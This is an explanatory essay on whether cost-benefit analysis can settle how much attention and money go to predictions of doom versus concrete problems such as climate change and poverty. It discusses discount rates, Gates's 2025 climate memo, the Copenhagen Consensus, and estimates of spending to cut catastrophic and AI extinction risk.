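# Can Cost-Benefit Reasoning Decide How Much Attention to Give Predictions of Doom and How Much to Concrete Social Problems?

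## What is being compared, and how cost-benefit analysis compares it

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by adding up its expected gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. Governments use it to choose among roads, flood defences and pollution rules. Some people would also use it for the broader and less precise question of how much attention a society should give to predictions that the world will end, and how much to problems such as climate change or misleading news, which do measurable harm without ending the world.

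Suppose a newspaper has room for one long investigation a month, and three reporters want the next slot. One has been talking to scientists who expect some danger to end the world within decades. Another wants to write about the many people climate change will kill. The third wants to show how much news outlets and social media feeds mislead the public, including about the other two subjects. The editor could not decide which investigation to print just by working out which of the three problems is worst.

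### Severity, money and attention

How bad a problem is depends on how many people it will kill or injure, and with what probability. How much money it should get also depends on what the money can achieve. A terrible problem with no known remedy may merit little more than some research funding, while a moderate problem with a cheap remedy may merit full funding immediately. How much attention it should get depends on whether anything would change if more people knew and cared. A government can pay for telescopes to track asteroids without public attention. Attention may matter more than money for slanted news, since much of the remedy is readers noticing the slant.

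Public agencies already treat some of these questions separately. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance under which its analysts would have valued a child's life at twice an adult's in sensitivity tests. The commission wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that how it calculates benefits is a separate issue from how it chooses priorities, and that it could still pay special attention to children without the doubled figure. The British finance ministry makes a similar distinction. Under the changes described in HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, a project whose benefits are less than its costs is not automatically poor value for money.

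Attention is harder to allocate than money. A finance ministry can move a million dollars from road repair to flood defence and know what it gave up. Nobody can do that with attention, because it has no price that reflects the good it might do. Advertisers pay for views, but the amount depends on what the viewer might buy, not on the social benefit of the viewer's concern. Attention also has no single owner, since editors, teachers, platforms, ministers and billions of readers each control a little of it. Nor is there a common budget. If a reader in Leeds stops worrying about asteroids, the spare hour does not pass to a malaria campaign in Nairobi and may well go to leisure instead. So even a perfect calculation that one problem deserves ten times the money of another would not show that it deserves ten times the headlines.

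### The arithmetic, on a flood barrier

Cost-benefit analysis is simple enough to work through by hand. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US Department of Transportation presentation for grant applicants, breaks it into six steps. The analyst describes what will happen if nobody builds the project, estimates the project's cost, projects its effects, puts a money value on them, converts future sums into present values, and finally considers anything that could not be measured.

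Suppose a river town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would kill 20 people. Engineers call this a 100-year flood. In FEMA's *Introduction to Benefit-Cost Analysis Unit 5 BCAs for Flood Mitigation Projects* (2019), a manual from the US disaster agency, the term means a 1% chance in any given year, not one flood every century. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26%. A barrier that would stop the flood costs $40 million, payable now, and lasts 30 years. For simplicity, the example counts deaths but not ruined houses.

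The expected value of an uncertain event is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In any year the town has a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 20, so the expected toll is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 deaths a year. No actual year will have 0.2 deaths. In about three out of four 30-year stretches nobody will die, and in the rest at least 20 people will. The figure is an average over many such towns, and officials use it to measure the danger. The Washington Military Department's *Flood BCA Guidance*, for example, defines risk as expected future losses.

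The same multiplication works, at least on paper, for human extinction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by applied economists in Taiwan, draws on earlier estimates that put the annual chance of an asteroid or comet wiping out humanity at between one in a billion and one in 100 million. With roughly eight billion people alive, the higher figure gives 80 expected deaths a year, as many as would be expected across 400 riverside towns. This leaves out the generations who would never exist. But the extinction estimate has weaker evidence behind it. Where official flood maps are inadequate, a town can hire licensed engineers to study how its river flows. Most global catastrophes have no record of past frequency, and according to the paper, most studies rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or specialist opinion.

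To compare 0.2 deaths with $40 million, the analyst needs a value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million as the current American figure for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million; the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise. It is not the price of a particular person's life, and few people would accept $14.2 million to die. It lets the analyst add different kinds of benefit together. In its example of a bridge over a railway crossing, the department adds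 $403,155 a year of drivers' saved time to $9.59 million a year of prevented deaths.

For the town, preventing 0.2 deaths a year, valued at $14.2 million each, gives a benefit of $2.84 million a year, or $85.2 million over 30 years. That is more than twice the cost of the barrier, but most of the benefit comes late, and analysts value later gains less, using a yearly rate called the discount rate. At a 3% rate, $100 arriving in 30 years is worth about $41 today, and at 7% it is worth about $13.

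HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explained why the British government discounts future costs and benefits, and built a rate of 3.5% from three parts. Half a percentage point was for plain impatience. Two points reflected the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them. The remaining point allowed for catastrophe and other unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out. The government has since cut the rate to 3% after a review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, as the University of York (2026) reported in November.

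In the United States, by contrast, the White House budget office raised the discount rate from 3.1% back to 7% in April 2025, and FEMA applied the change to flood projects. At 3.1%, the 30 years of benefits from the town's barrier are worth $55.0 million today and the barrier passes, but at 7% the same benefits are worth $35.2 million and it fails.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) also identified where a standard discount rate stops being useful. They recommended a lower rate, 1.5% for the first 30 years, for projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are greatest when society is in deep trouble. For the largest projects, and for effects more than 125 years away, they recommended analysing people's welfare directly instead of using a standard rate. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares small changes in a world that otherwise carries on, so it is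 hard to apply to a danger that might end that world.

The difference between total and marginal benefit also matters a good deal in arguments about priorities. The total benefit of a project is everything it achieves, and the marginal benefit is what the next unit of money achieves. Suppose the barrier is three metres high. The first two metres would cost $20 million and save 18 of the 20 people, and the third would cost another $20 million and save the other two.

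| | Cost | Expected deaths prevented per year | Present benefit at 3.1% | Present benefit at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two metres | $20m | 0.18 | $49.5m | $31.7m |
| Third metre | $20m | 0.02 | $5.5m | $3.5m |
| Whole barrier | $40m | 0.20 | $55.0m | $35.2m |

At 3.1% the whole barrier passes, but only because the gains from the first two metres outweigh the loss on the third, which returns about a quarter of its cost. At 7% the whole barrier fails, but a two-metre wall would still be worth its cost. The newspaper editor faces the same problem. Her first investigation of a neglected danger may change what officials do, while a fiftieth article on a famous one probably won't, even if the famous danger is much worse.

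Cost-benefit analysis counts only the effects that analysts include. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports. USDOT also no longer recommends putting a dollar value on cuts in carbon dioxide. Uncertainty is a fair reason to give a range of values, but when the value is left out, the harm adds nothing to the total, even if it kills many people.

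### What makes something a doom narrative

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which the survivors can recover. Usage varies, though. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses "existential risk" for extinction only and "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could cause death on a global scale, including extinction. Anyone comparing two estimates has to check how each author defines the terms, because a 10% chance of global catastrophe may include a far smaller chance of extinction.

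Avoidable deaths are those that a feasible policy would prevent. If the town can afford a three-metre wall, all of its 0.2 expected deaths a year are avoidable; if it can afford only a two-metre wall, 0.18 are. The benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis should count only avoidable deaths, which for most problems are fewer than total deaths. A concrete problem is a harm that is already happening or well measured, and that known policies can reduce.

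A doom narrative is a claim that civilisation or humanity is likely to end, which the people making it use as a reason to put that danger first. An astronomer who asks for telescope money because of a one-in-100-million risk is not telling a doom narrative, since she does not think the end is likely. Neither is a cosmologist who expects the sun to swallow the Earth but draws no conclusion about this year's budget. Noahpinion's *Don't be a doomer*, a blog post written during Joe Biden's presidency, gives many real examples, most of them about Covid, climate change, environmental destruction or capitalism. It cites a newsletter article whose title includes the words "The End of Civilization, and We Should Be Acting Like It".

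The label "doom narrative" describes the form of a claim and does not settle whether the claim is true. If astronomers found a ten-kilometre asteroid due to hit the Earth next spring, their announcement would be a doom narrative, and everyone should stop what they were doing and listen. Noahpinion argues that the popular examples are badly overstated and supports this with evidence on poverty, Covid deaths and emissions, which is the right way to argue the point. The post still accepts that a world war might destroy civilisation.

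People who disagree about the editor's slot tend to hold one of four positions on whether this arithmetic can help her. Some would rank every problem by its expected harm and by how much of that harm a policy can prevent, without reserving any attention for the end of the world. Bill Gates argued along these lines in a 2025 memo on climate. Others reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, already favours spending much more on preventing catastrophe. A third group would put proven harms first, because the evidence for them is firm and people are already suffering from them. A fourth group denies that the calculation can decide the question, because they doubt that everything at stake can be measured in one unit.

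## The case for ranking every problem by the harm it does

Someone who ranks problems by preventable harm would tell the newspaper editor to print the investigation that could prevent the most suffering, regardless of how frightening its subject is.

The argument behind this advice starts from the claim that a child who dies of measles loses as much as a child who drowns in a flood. If a government can save more children by spending $1 million on measles vaccine than on flood defences, then moving the money to vaccine means fewer children die, and anyone who objects has to explain why the cause of death should matter. The government should keep moving money until the next million would do equal good in either place. It eventually reaches that point because the children who are cheapest to reach tend to get their vaccine first, so each further million saves fewer.

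A doom narrative stops people from making this comparison. Someone who believes that civilisation will end unless emissions fall has no use for an estimate of how many measles deaths a tenth of a degree of warming is worth, since no number would be enough. Cutting emissions then takes priority over every other problem, whatever it costs. That may be right if the belief is true, but if it is false, people die whom the money could have saved.

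### Bill Gates's memo

The best-known recent version of this argument came from Bill Gates, whose foundation pays for vaccines and other health programmes in poor countries. On 28 October 2025, he addressed *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025) to the delegates to COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil. He rejected what he called the doomsday view, that climate change will decimate civilisation within a few decades and that "nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature." He expects 2°C to 3°C of warming by 2100, with serious consequences, above all for the poor, but thinks people will be able to live well in most of the world. He still called every tenth of a degree of warming prevented "hugely beneficial".

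He argued that the doomsday view makes climate campaigners and officials concentrate on near-term emissions targets, and that weak climate projects take money and attention from better ways of helping people. He gave two examples. The government of a low-income country banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, and harvests collapsed. Wealthy shareholders pressed development lenders to stop financing fossil fuel projects, which made power stations harder for poor countries to afford and had almost no effect on global emissions. In both cases people put emissions ahead of welfare, but neither case shows that they did so because they believed in doomsday, since a government can adopt a harmful fertiliser ban without that belief.

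Gates would judge climate policy by human welfare instead of temperature. The global temperature does not show whether a farmer whose crop fails can still afford food, or whether the local clinic can cope after a flood. He suggested the UN's Human Development Index as one alternative. It scores countries from 0 to 1, with Switzerland at 0.96 and South Sudan at 0.33. By his figures, health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million people a year, and heat kills about 500,000.

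Money for those health problems was shrinking as he wrote. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, faced a 25% drop in funding over the next five years compared with the previous five. By Gates's account, Gavi had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, at an average of a little more than $1,000 each. Saving the next life will probably cost more, but Gates also cited estimates of under $5,000. Even $5,000 is cheap by the standards of the US Department of Transportation, which would count a road project as worthwhile at 2,800 times that price per life saved. Gates blamed the shrinking funds on rich countries cutting aid and poor ones struggling with debt. He did not say that climate spending had caused the shortfall.

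Gates's most interesting evidence concerns economic growth. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab projected the deaths that climate change will cause this century. When they accounted for the growth economists expect in poor countries, the projected deaths fell by more than half. Gates concluded that faster growth would save still more people, and that "development is adaptation". It is reasonable to infer that faster growth would help more, but the Chicago finding doesn't settle the harder question of whether an extra dollar of aid produces much growth.

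Gates also described his rule in two ways that can lead to different decisions. In one place he wanted the world to deal with problems "in proportion to the suffering they cause", and in another to choose whatever brings the highest return for human welfare. Suppose one disease kills nine million people a year and costs $50,000 per life saved, while another kills one million and costs $1,000 per life saved. Dividing $100 million in proportion to deaths sends $90 million to the deadlier disease and saves 11,800 people. Spending all of it on the other disease saves 100,000. Choosing the highest return is clearly the better rule, and Gates's position is strongest when he uses it.

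Gates does not appear to have changed his view since. In November 2026 the Indonesian outlet JawaPos published *Bill Gates Tinjau Ulang Strategi Iklim* ("Bill Gates Reviews Climate Strategy"; Diniar, 2026), but the article summarises a Forbes piece, and its direct quotations from Gates match the 2025 memo.

Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has argued against climate alarm for years, agreed with the memo within days. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, called climate change a real but relative risk and global temperature a poor target for policy. He prefers a wider set of goals, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. Hulme is closer to Gates in rejecting predictions of doom than in ranking problems by the harm they do, because someone with separate goals still has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

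### The Copenhagen Consensus

The most explicit attempt to rank problems this way is the Copenhagen Consensus, which the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg launched in 2004. In the early rounds, specialists wrote papers on what various policies would cost and achieve, and a panel of eminent economists ranked the policies. The policies near the top of the 2004 ranking were fighting AIDS and malaria, supplying vitamins and minerals to malnourished people, and freeing trade. Climate policies were near the bottom. For a 2009 round on climate alone, the Copenhagen Consensus Center asked how the world should spend up to $250 billion a year for ten years, and commissioned 21 papers for the panel. The economists ranked research into geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, first and carbon pricing last.

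The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Methodology* describes how economists divide a policy's benefits in dollars by its costs to get a benefit-cost ratio. For its latest round, in 2023, the centre required at least $15 of benefits for each dollar spent. The economists count only spending beyond what the world already does, and only in the poorer half of the world. They tie the value of a statistical life to income, which put it at $98,700 there in 2020. The American figure is more than 100 times higher, so nobody could fairly compare these ratios with American ones without first deciding whether a life in Malawi should count for less.

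Twelve policies met the Copenhagen Consensus Center's criterion of a $15 return on each dollar spent. Together they would cost about $41 billion a year, and the centre expects them to save 4.2 million lives a year. Its *Interventions not meeting the $15 return on the dollar criteria* explains why other policies failed, and its *Climate Change* gives an earlier estimate for green energy research.

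| Policy | Benefit per dollar | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic government purchasing | $125 | Yes |
| Childhood immunisation | $101 | Yes |
| Bed nets against malaria | $48 | Yes |
| Nutrition for mothers and infants | $18 | Yes |
| Green energy research (earlier estimate) | $11 | No |
| Peacekeeping after a treaty | about $5 | No |
| Clean drinking water | $4 | No |
| Sanitation | $3 | No |
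| Globally coordinated carbon tax | about $2 | No |

The table ranks policies, not problems. Climate change has no single ratio because research returns $11 per dollar and a carbon tax returns $2. War is one of the worst things that happen to people, but the centre found few policies that reliably prevent it. Corruption is nearly as hard to fight, yet the policy with the highest ratio, moving government purchasing online, is partly an anti-corruption measure. So a problem may rank low only because economists picked the wrong policy or nobody has invented the right one.

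The ratios can also change a lot. In 2015 the centre estimated that protected marine areas would return $24 per dollar. The estimate dropped to a few dollars when later research included the cost to people who could no longer fish there. The 2023 papers appeared in *Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals 2016-2030*, a supplement to the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*. According to its opening notice, the papers did not go through the journal's standard peer review, although outside peers read the final manuscripts. The Gates Foundation paid for the project, so the list is not independent support for Gates's memo.

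Critics have complained most about the discount rate. *The Copenhagen conundrum* reports the charge that the economists discriminate against environmental problems by discounting later benefits too heavily. The 2023 papers use 8%. At that rate, $100 of benefit in 2080 counts for about $1.60 today, while at a flat 3% it counts for about $20. The difference matters for climate policy because, in one study the centre cites, the benefits do not exceed the costs until after 2080.

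The centre replies that people in poor countries do not put that much weight on the distant future, and that a very low discount rate would also inflate the benefits of schooling and tuberculosis treatment. The second point is true, but a lower rate most increases the value of benefits that arrive latest. Climate policy would therefore probably rank higher unless economists also traced the effects of each cured patient through later generations, which would take a lot of guesswork.

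Critics have also objected to the choice of options. The economist Richard Tol, quoted in a World Bank blog post, called the method "inadequate for a problem like climate change". Tol sees climate policy as a long programme that combines emissions cuts, research and preparation for a warmer world, and each part affects what the others achieve. A table that scores the parts one at a time leaves out these effects. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who has advised the UN on development, wrote in *Nature* that the 2004 exercise, whose expert panel consisted of eight economists, had failed to link scientists and policymakers effectively.

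Lomborg has since made a broader claim. *Come e perché i Paesi ricchi sono stati distratti dal clima* (Lomborg, 2026), an Italian article written with a former World Bank chief economist, argues that progress in human welfare stalled just as rich countries turned their attention to climate. *Climat et développement* (Messéant, 2026) names the co-author as Indermit Gill and summarises their argument as a claim that rich countries' priority on climate slows poor countries' development. The timing is weak evidence for that claim, because Covid and rising debt hit poor countries in the same years and either could have stalled progress on its own.

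### Whether climate money and aid money compete

This dispute is partly about how budgets work, and the two sides often have different budgets in mind. In *On the Gates climate memo*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) agreed with Gates that the recent aid cuts are a catastrophe but doubted that cutting climate spending would reverse them. The world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, and middle- and high-income countries spent most of it at home, on things such as power lines, electric cars and heating. If the US government cancelled its green subsidies, Hausfather expected that the savings would go to other domestic priorities.

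Gates had already responded to this objection at a Caltech event, where he asked of his critics, "What world do they live in?" (Axios, *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift*, 2025). He said that foreign aid budgets often do force a choice between climate and health. Philanthropists face the same choice. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported him saying at the same event that he had moved some of his own efforts from preventing climate change to reducing disease and malnutrition. He also told Axios that his funding for both causes was rising, which was possible only because his total funding was growing.

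Gates is right about a fixed aid budget, where a dollar spent on solar panels in Malawi is a dollar less for vaccines there. Hausfather largely accepts this. In the poorest countries, he would put adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming) ahead of emissions cuts, and he would reconsider limits on financing natural gas in sub-Saharan Africa. But Hausfather is right about the far larger sums that richer countries spend on themselves.

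If vaccines save a life for every $5,000 spent, moving $100 million within an aid budget from a weak climate project to vaccines saves 20,000 people, minus whatever good the project would have done. Cancelling $100 million of heat pump subsidies in Ohio saves nobody in Malawi unless Congress votes to send the money there. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected saving is 200 people, minus the benefits of the lost emissions cuts. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea that climate action must come at the expense of health "a provable fallacy" (Mann, 2025). He is right about most climate spending, but an aid minister choosing between climate and health proposals for the same budget does face that trade-off.

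The ranking may also have unintended political effects. President Trump welcomed the memo as an admission that climate change was a hoax, and Gates called this "a gigantic misreading". In Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), the Princeton scientist Michael Oppenheimer warned that opponents of climate action were bound to misuse Gates's words. If an argument for better priorities leads voters to drop climate policy without adding any aid, the cost-benefit calculation should include that loss.

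### Whether the problems are separate, and how bad warming could get

Other replies to Gates concern facts. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), a panel discussion a week after the memo, Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy, said that Gates pictures the world's problems as a row of buckets, with climate at the far end and too little money to reach it. She sees climate change as a hole in every bucket, because it makes hunger, poverty and disease worse. Gates had said he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming in exchange for an end to malaria. Most people would make that trade, but it isn't available. Mann, answering Gates, applied Hayhoe's point to malaria, which warming will make worse.

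These links change the estimates, but the calculation is still necessary. An economist should credit an emissions cut with the malaria it prevents and the cleaner air from burning less coal, but she may still find that bed nets prevent far more malaria per dollar over the next 20 years. The links also run in the other direction, since a well-fed child is more likely to survive the illnesses that follow a flood. Hayhoe observes, more usefully, that many policies serve both aims. For instance, solar panels and batteries can bring electricity to remote villages, and cleaner stoves protect both forests and people's lungs.

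There is almost no disagreement about extinction. Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting that climate change would wipe out humanity in this century or the next couple, and she called the view Gates attacked a straw man. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, objected to a "false binary" that leaves out everything between a tolerable future and the end of the world. Hausfather added that almost nothing except a giant asteroid, or possibly nuclear war, could kill everyone. Famine, poverty and most wars could not do so either, and nobody thinks them unimportant. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses climate change because humanity will survive it, but Gates did not dismiss it. As Hausfather acknowledged, Gates more or less proposed treating climate change as one serious problem among many.

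The doomsday view that Gates attacked does have some adherents, though few are scientists. Mann, who has long criticised climate doomism, cited a freelance writer's announcement that "it may be too late". Senior officials sometimes use similar language. At the COP31 summit in November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described the world as on "the path to mutually assured destruction", borrowing a phrase from nuclear strategy, though he also insisted that governments could still limit the damage (*Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026). Gates named nobody who held the view, so it is hard to tell how much it has affected spending.

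Hausfather's most serious objection is about uncertainty. Current policies point to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, but the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect, and the same policies could bring 3.7°C or more. Suppose, for illustration, that damage rises with the square of warming. If warming is certain to be 2.7°C, the damage is 7.29 units. If warming is equally likely to be 1.7°C or 3.7°C, the average warming is the same, but the average damage is 8.29 units, or 14% more. Ranking climate policy by its best-guess outcome therefore places it too low. Cost-benefit analysis can account for this by averaging the damage across the possible outcomes, at least when analysts have probabilities they trust.

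### Where values come in

Better forecasts and clearer budgets would not end the argument, because people can agree on what warming will do in 2150 and still disagree about how much a death then should count today. An analyst who applies a discount rate answers that question, whether or not they have thought about it. People can also disagree about what counts at all. Swain described a world 2.5°C to 3°C warmer as a catastrophe for all the planet's ecosystems. By Gates's measure, losing a coral reef matters only to the extent that people lose food, income or pleasure from it.

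Responsibility is harder still to fit into the ranking. Hayhoe told the panel that she became a climate scientist partly because climate change is so unfair, doing most harm to poor people who did least to cause it. Someone who ranks problems purely by preventable harm gives that fact no extra weight. If vaccines save more lives per dollar than sea walls, then by that ranking rich countries should pay for vaccines, even in a place that their own emissions helped to flood. Many people would say that those countries owe the sea wall first. A man who breaks his neighbour's window still owes his neighbour the repair, even if a hospital would do more good with the money.

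## The case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours preventing catastrophe

A one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone alive comes to about eight million expected deaths. By Gates's figures, health problems linked to poverty kill that many people every year. So the method that Gates and Lomborg use to argue against climate alarm can also support spending a great deal to prevent other predicted disasters.

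People who take this position agree that governments should rank problems by preventable harm, but they think most rankings leave out some of the largest harms because a war or plague that has not happened yet has no death toll. They also think the deaths such events would cause among people already alive are enough to justify heavy spending on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. Many arguments about extinction rest instead on the vast number of people who would never be born.

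Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, made an early version of the argument in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), which covers asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner worked backwards from existing budgets to the odds of disaster that would justify them, as the law professor Edward Parson explains in a review of the book (Parson (2007), in *The Big One*). About $4 million a year went on the asteroid threat. Posner estimated that an asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. Spending $4 million a year was therefore enough only if the yearly chance of such a strike was about one in 800 million, but the estimated chance was about one in 250,000. Parson found the case for doing more about each danger persuasive, but thought Posner had applied his general method unevenly.

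In May 2023, leading AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Bill Gates. The one-sentence statement gives no probability of extinction and does not rank AI above pandemics or nuclear war, so it is not a doom narrative. The signatories wanted AI risk to be among the world's priorities, and cost-benefit analysis is one way to work out how high it should rank.

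### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in a 2025 book on longtermism. They consider nuclear war, AI disasters and engineered pandemics, which are caused by germs altered in a laboratory. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not the survivors recover.

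They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. They estimate that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

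Shulman and Thornley then list measures the US government could take, and most of the money would go on pandemics.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against pandemics | $176.4bn |
| A network that tests rivers and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4bn |
| More staff for the treaty that bans biological weapons | $0.8bn |
| Reducing nuclear risk, for example by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | up to $10bn |
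| Research on AI safety and governance | up to $10bn |
| Total | $319.6bn |

They round the total up to $400 billion and expect the package to cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of that risk. They support this estimate with a thought experiment rather than a model, asking the reader to picture a huge number of worlds like this one, differing in whatever is uncertain, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them.

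The benefit is the fall in each person's probability of death, multiplied by the population and by the value of a statistical life. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. The sum is therefore:

0.00055 × 330 million people × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 181,500 expected lives saved. The $7 million per life was the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost. With the department's current figure of $14.2 million per life, the discounted benefit would be about $1.3 trillion.

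These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The package also passes when benefits to future generations are left out, because about 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans who are already alive. On the cautious inputs, those years are worth $517 billion.

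Perhaps the best argument for the package is in one of the chapter's footnotes. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is roughly 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures, which make up 94% of the package, would cost about $30 billion a year. A government could therefore justify nearly all of the spending without believing anything about the end of the world, provided the measures prevented one such pandemic in five, which Shulman and Thornley think they easily could.

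### Why they avoid the longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Many longtermists think the worst thing about extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards, an argument that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom popularised. Shulman and Thornley do not reject this argument, but they say a democratic government cannot base its policy on it.

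One reason is that many people do not accept the premise. The other is that the argument "overshoots", as Shulman and Thornley put it, because it justifies far more than its supporters usually ask for. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives. Then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100 million expected lives, worth $700 trillion at $7 million each, or more than 20 times what the United States produces in a year. Almost any sacrifice that reduced the risk this much would pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley imagine a government that pays researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, builds sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cuts pensions and medical care to fund it all. Most voters would turn against such a government.

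They also think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass that test anyway and each further measure achieves less. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though they have no data on how fast the returns diminish.

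Refuges are an exception. A well-stocked bunker would save few of the people alive today, but its occupants might rebuild civilisation, so it does badly in an ordinary analysis but well in a longtermist one. Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on refuges by what they call altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments rather than to protect themselves. The US Justice Department set a precedent when, in assessing rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

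Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should therefore try to persuade their fellow citizens, and should not press officials to spend more than those citizens would support. A longtermist might object that this leaves people born in 2150 dependent on the generosity of voters who will never meet them, but a government that ignored those voters would probably not last long enough to help anyone in 2150.

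### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums for AI alone. He starts from Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. To limit the danger, Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, which lost the country nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk of death over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that a similar expense could be worthwhile. He admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was fairly short and the 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

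His simplest calculation values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If spending could remove the whole risk, this would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.

Jones also built a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. Safety spending lowers a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years in the main version. The person keeps adding to it until the next dollar would bring more enjoyment if they consumed it. At that point:

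safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8%.

The more detailed main version assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

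| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count for modestly more than nothing | 29.5 |

He also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1%. In the other third or so it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger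 than anything we're spending now".

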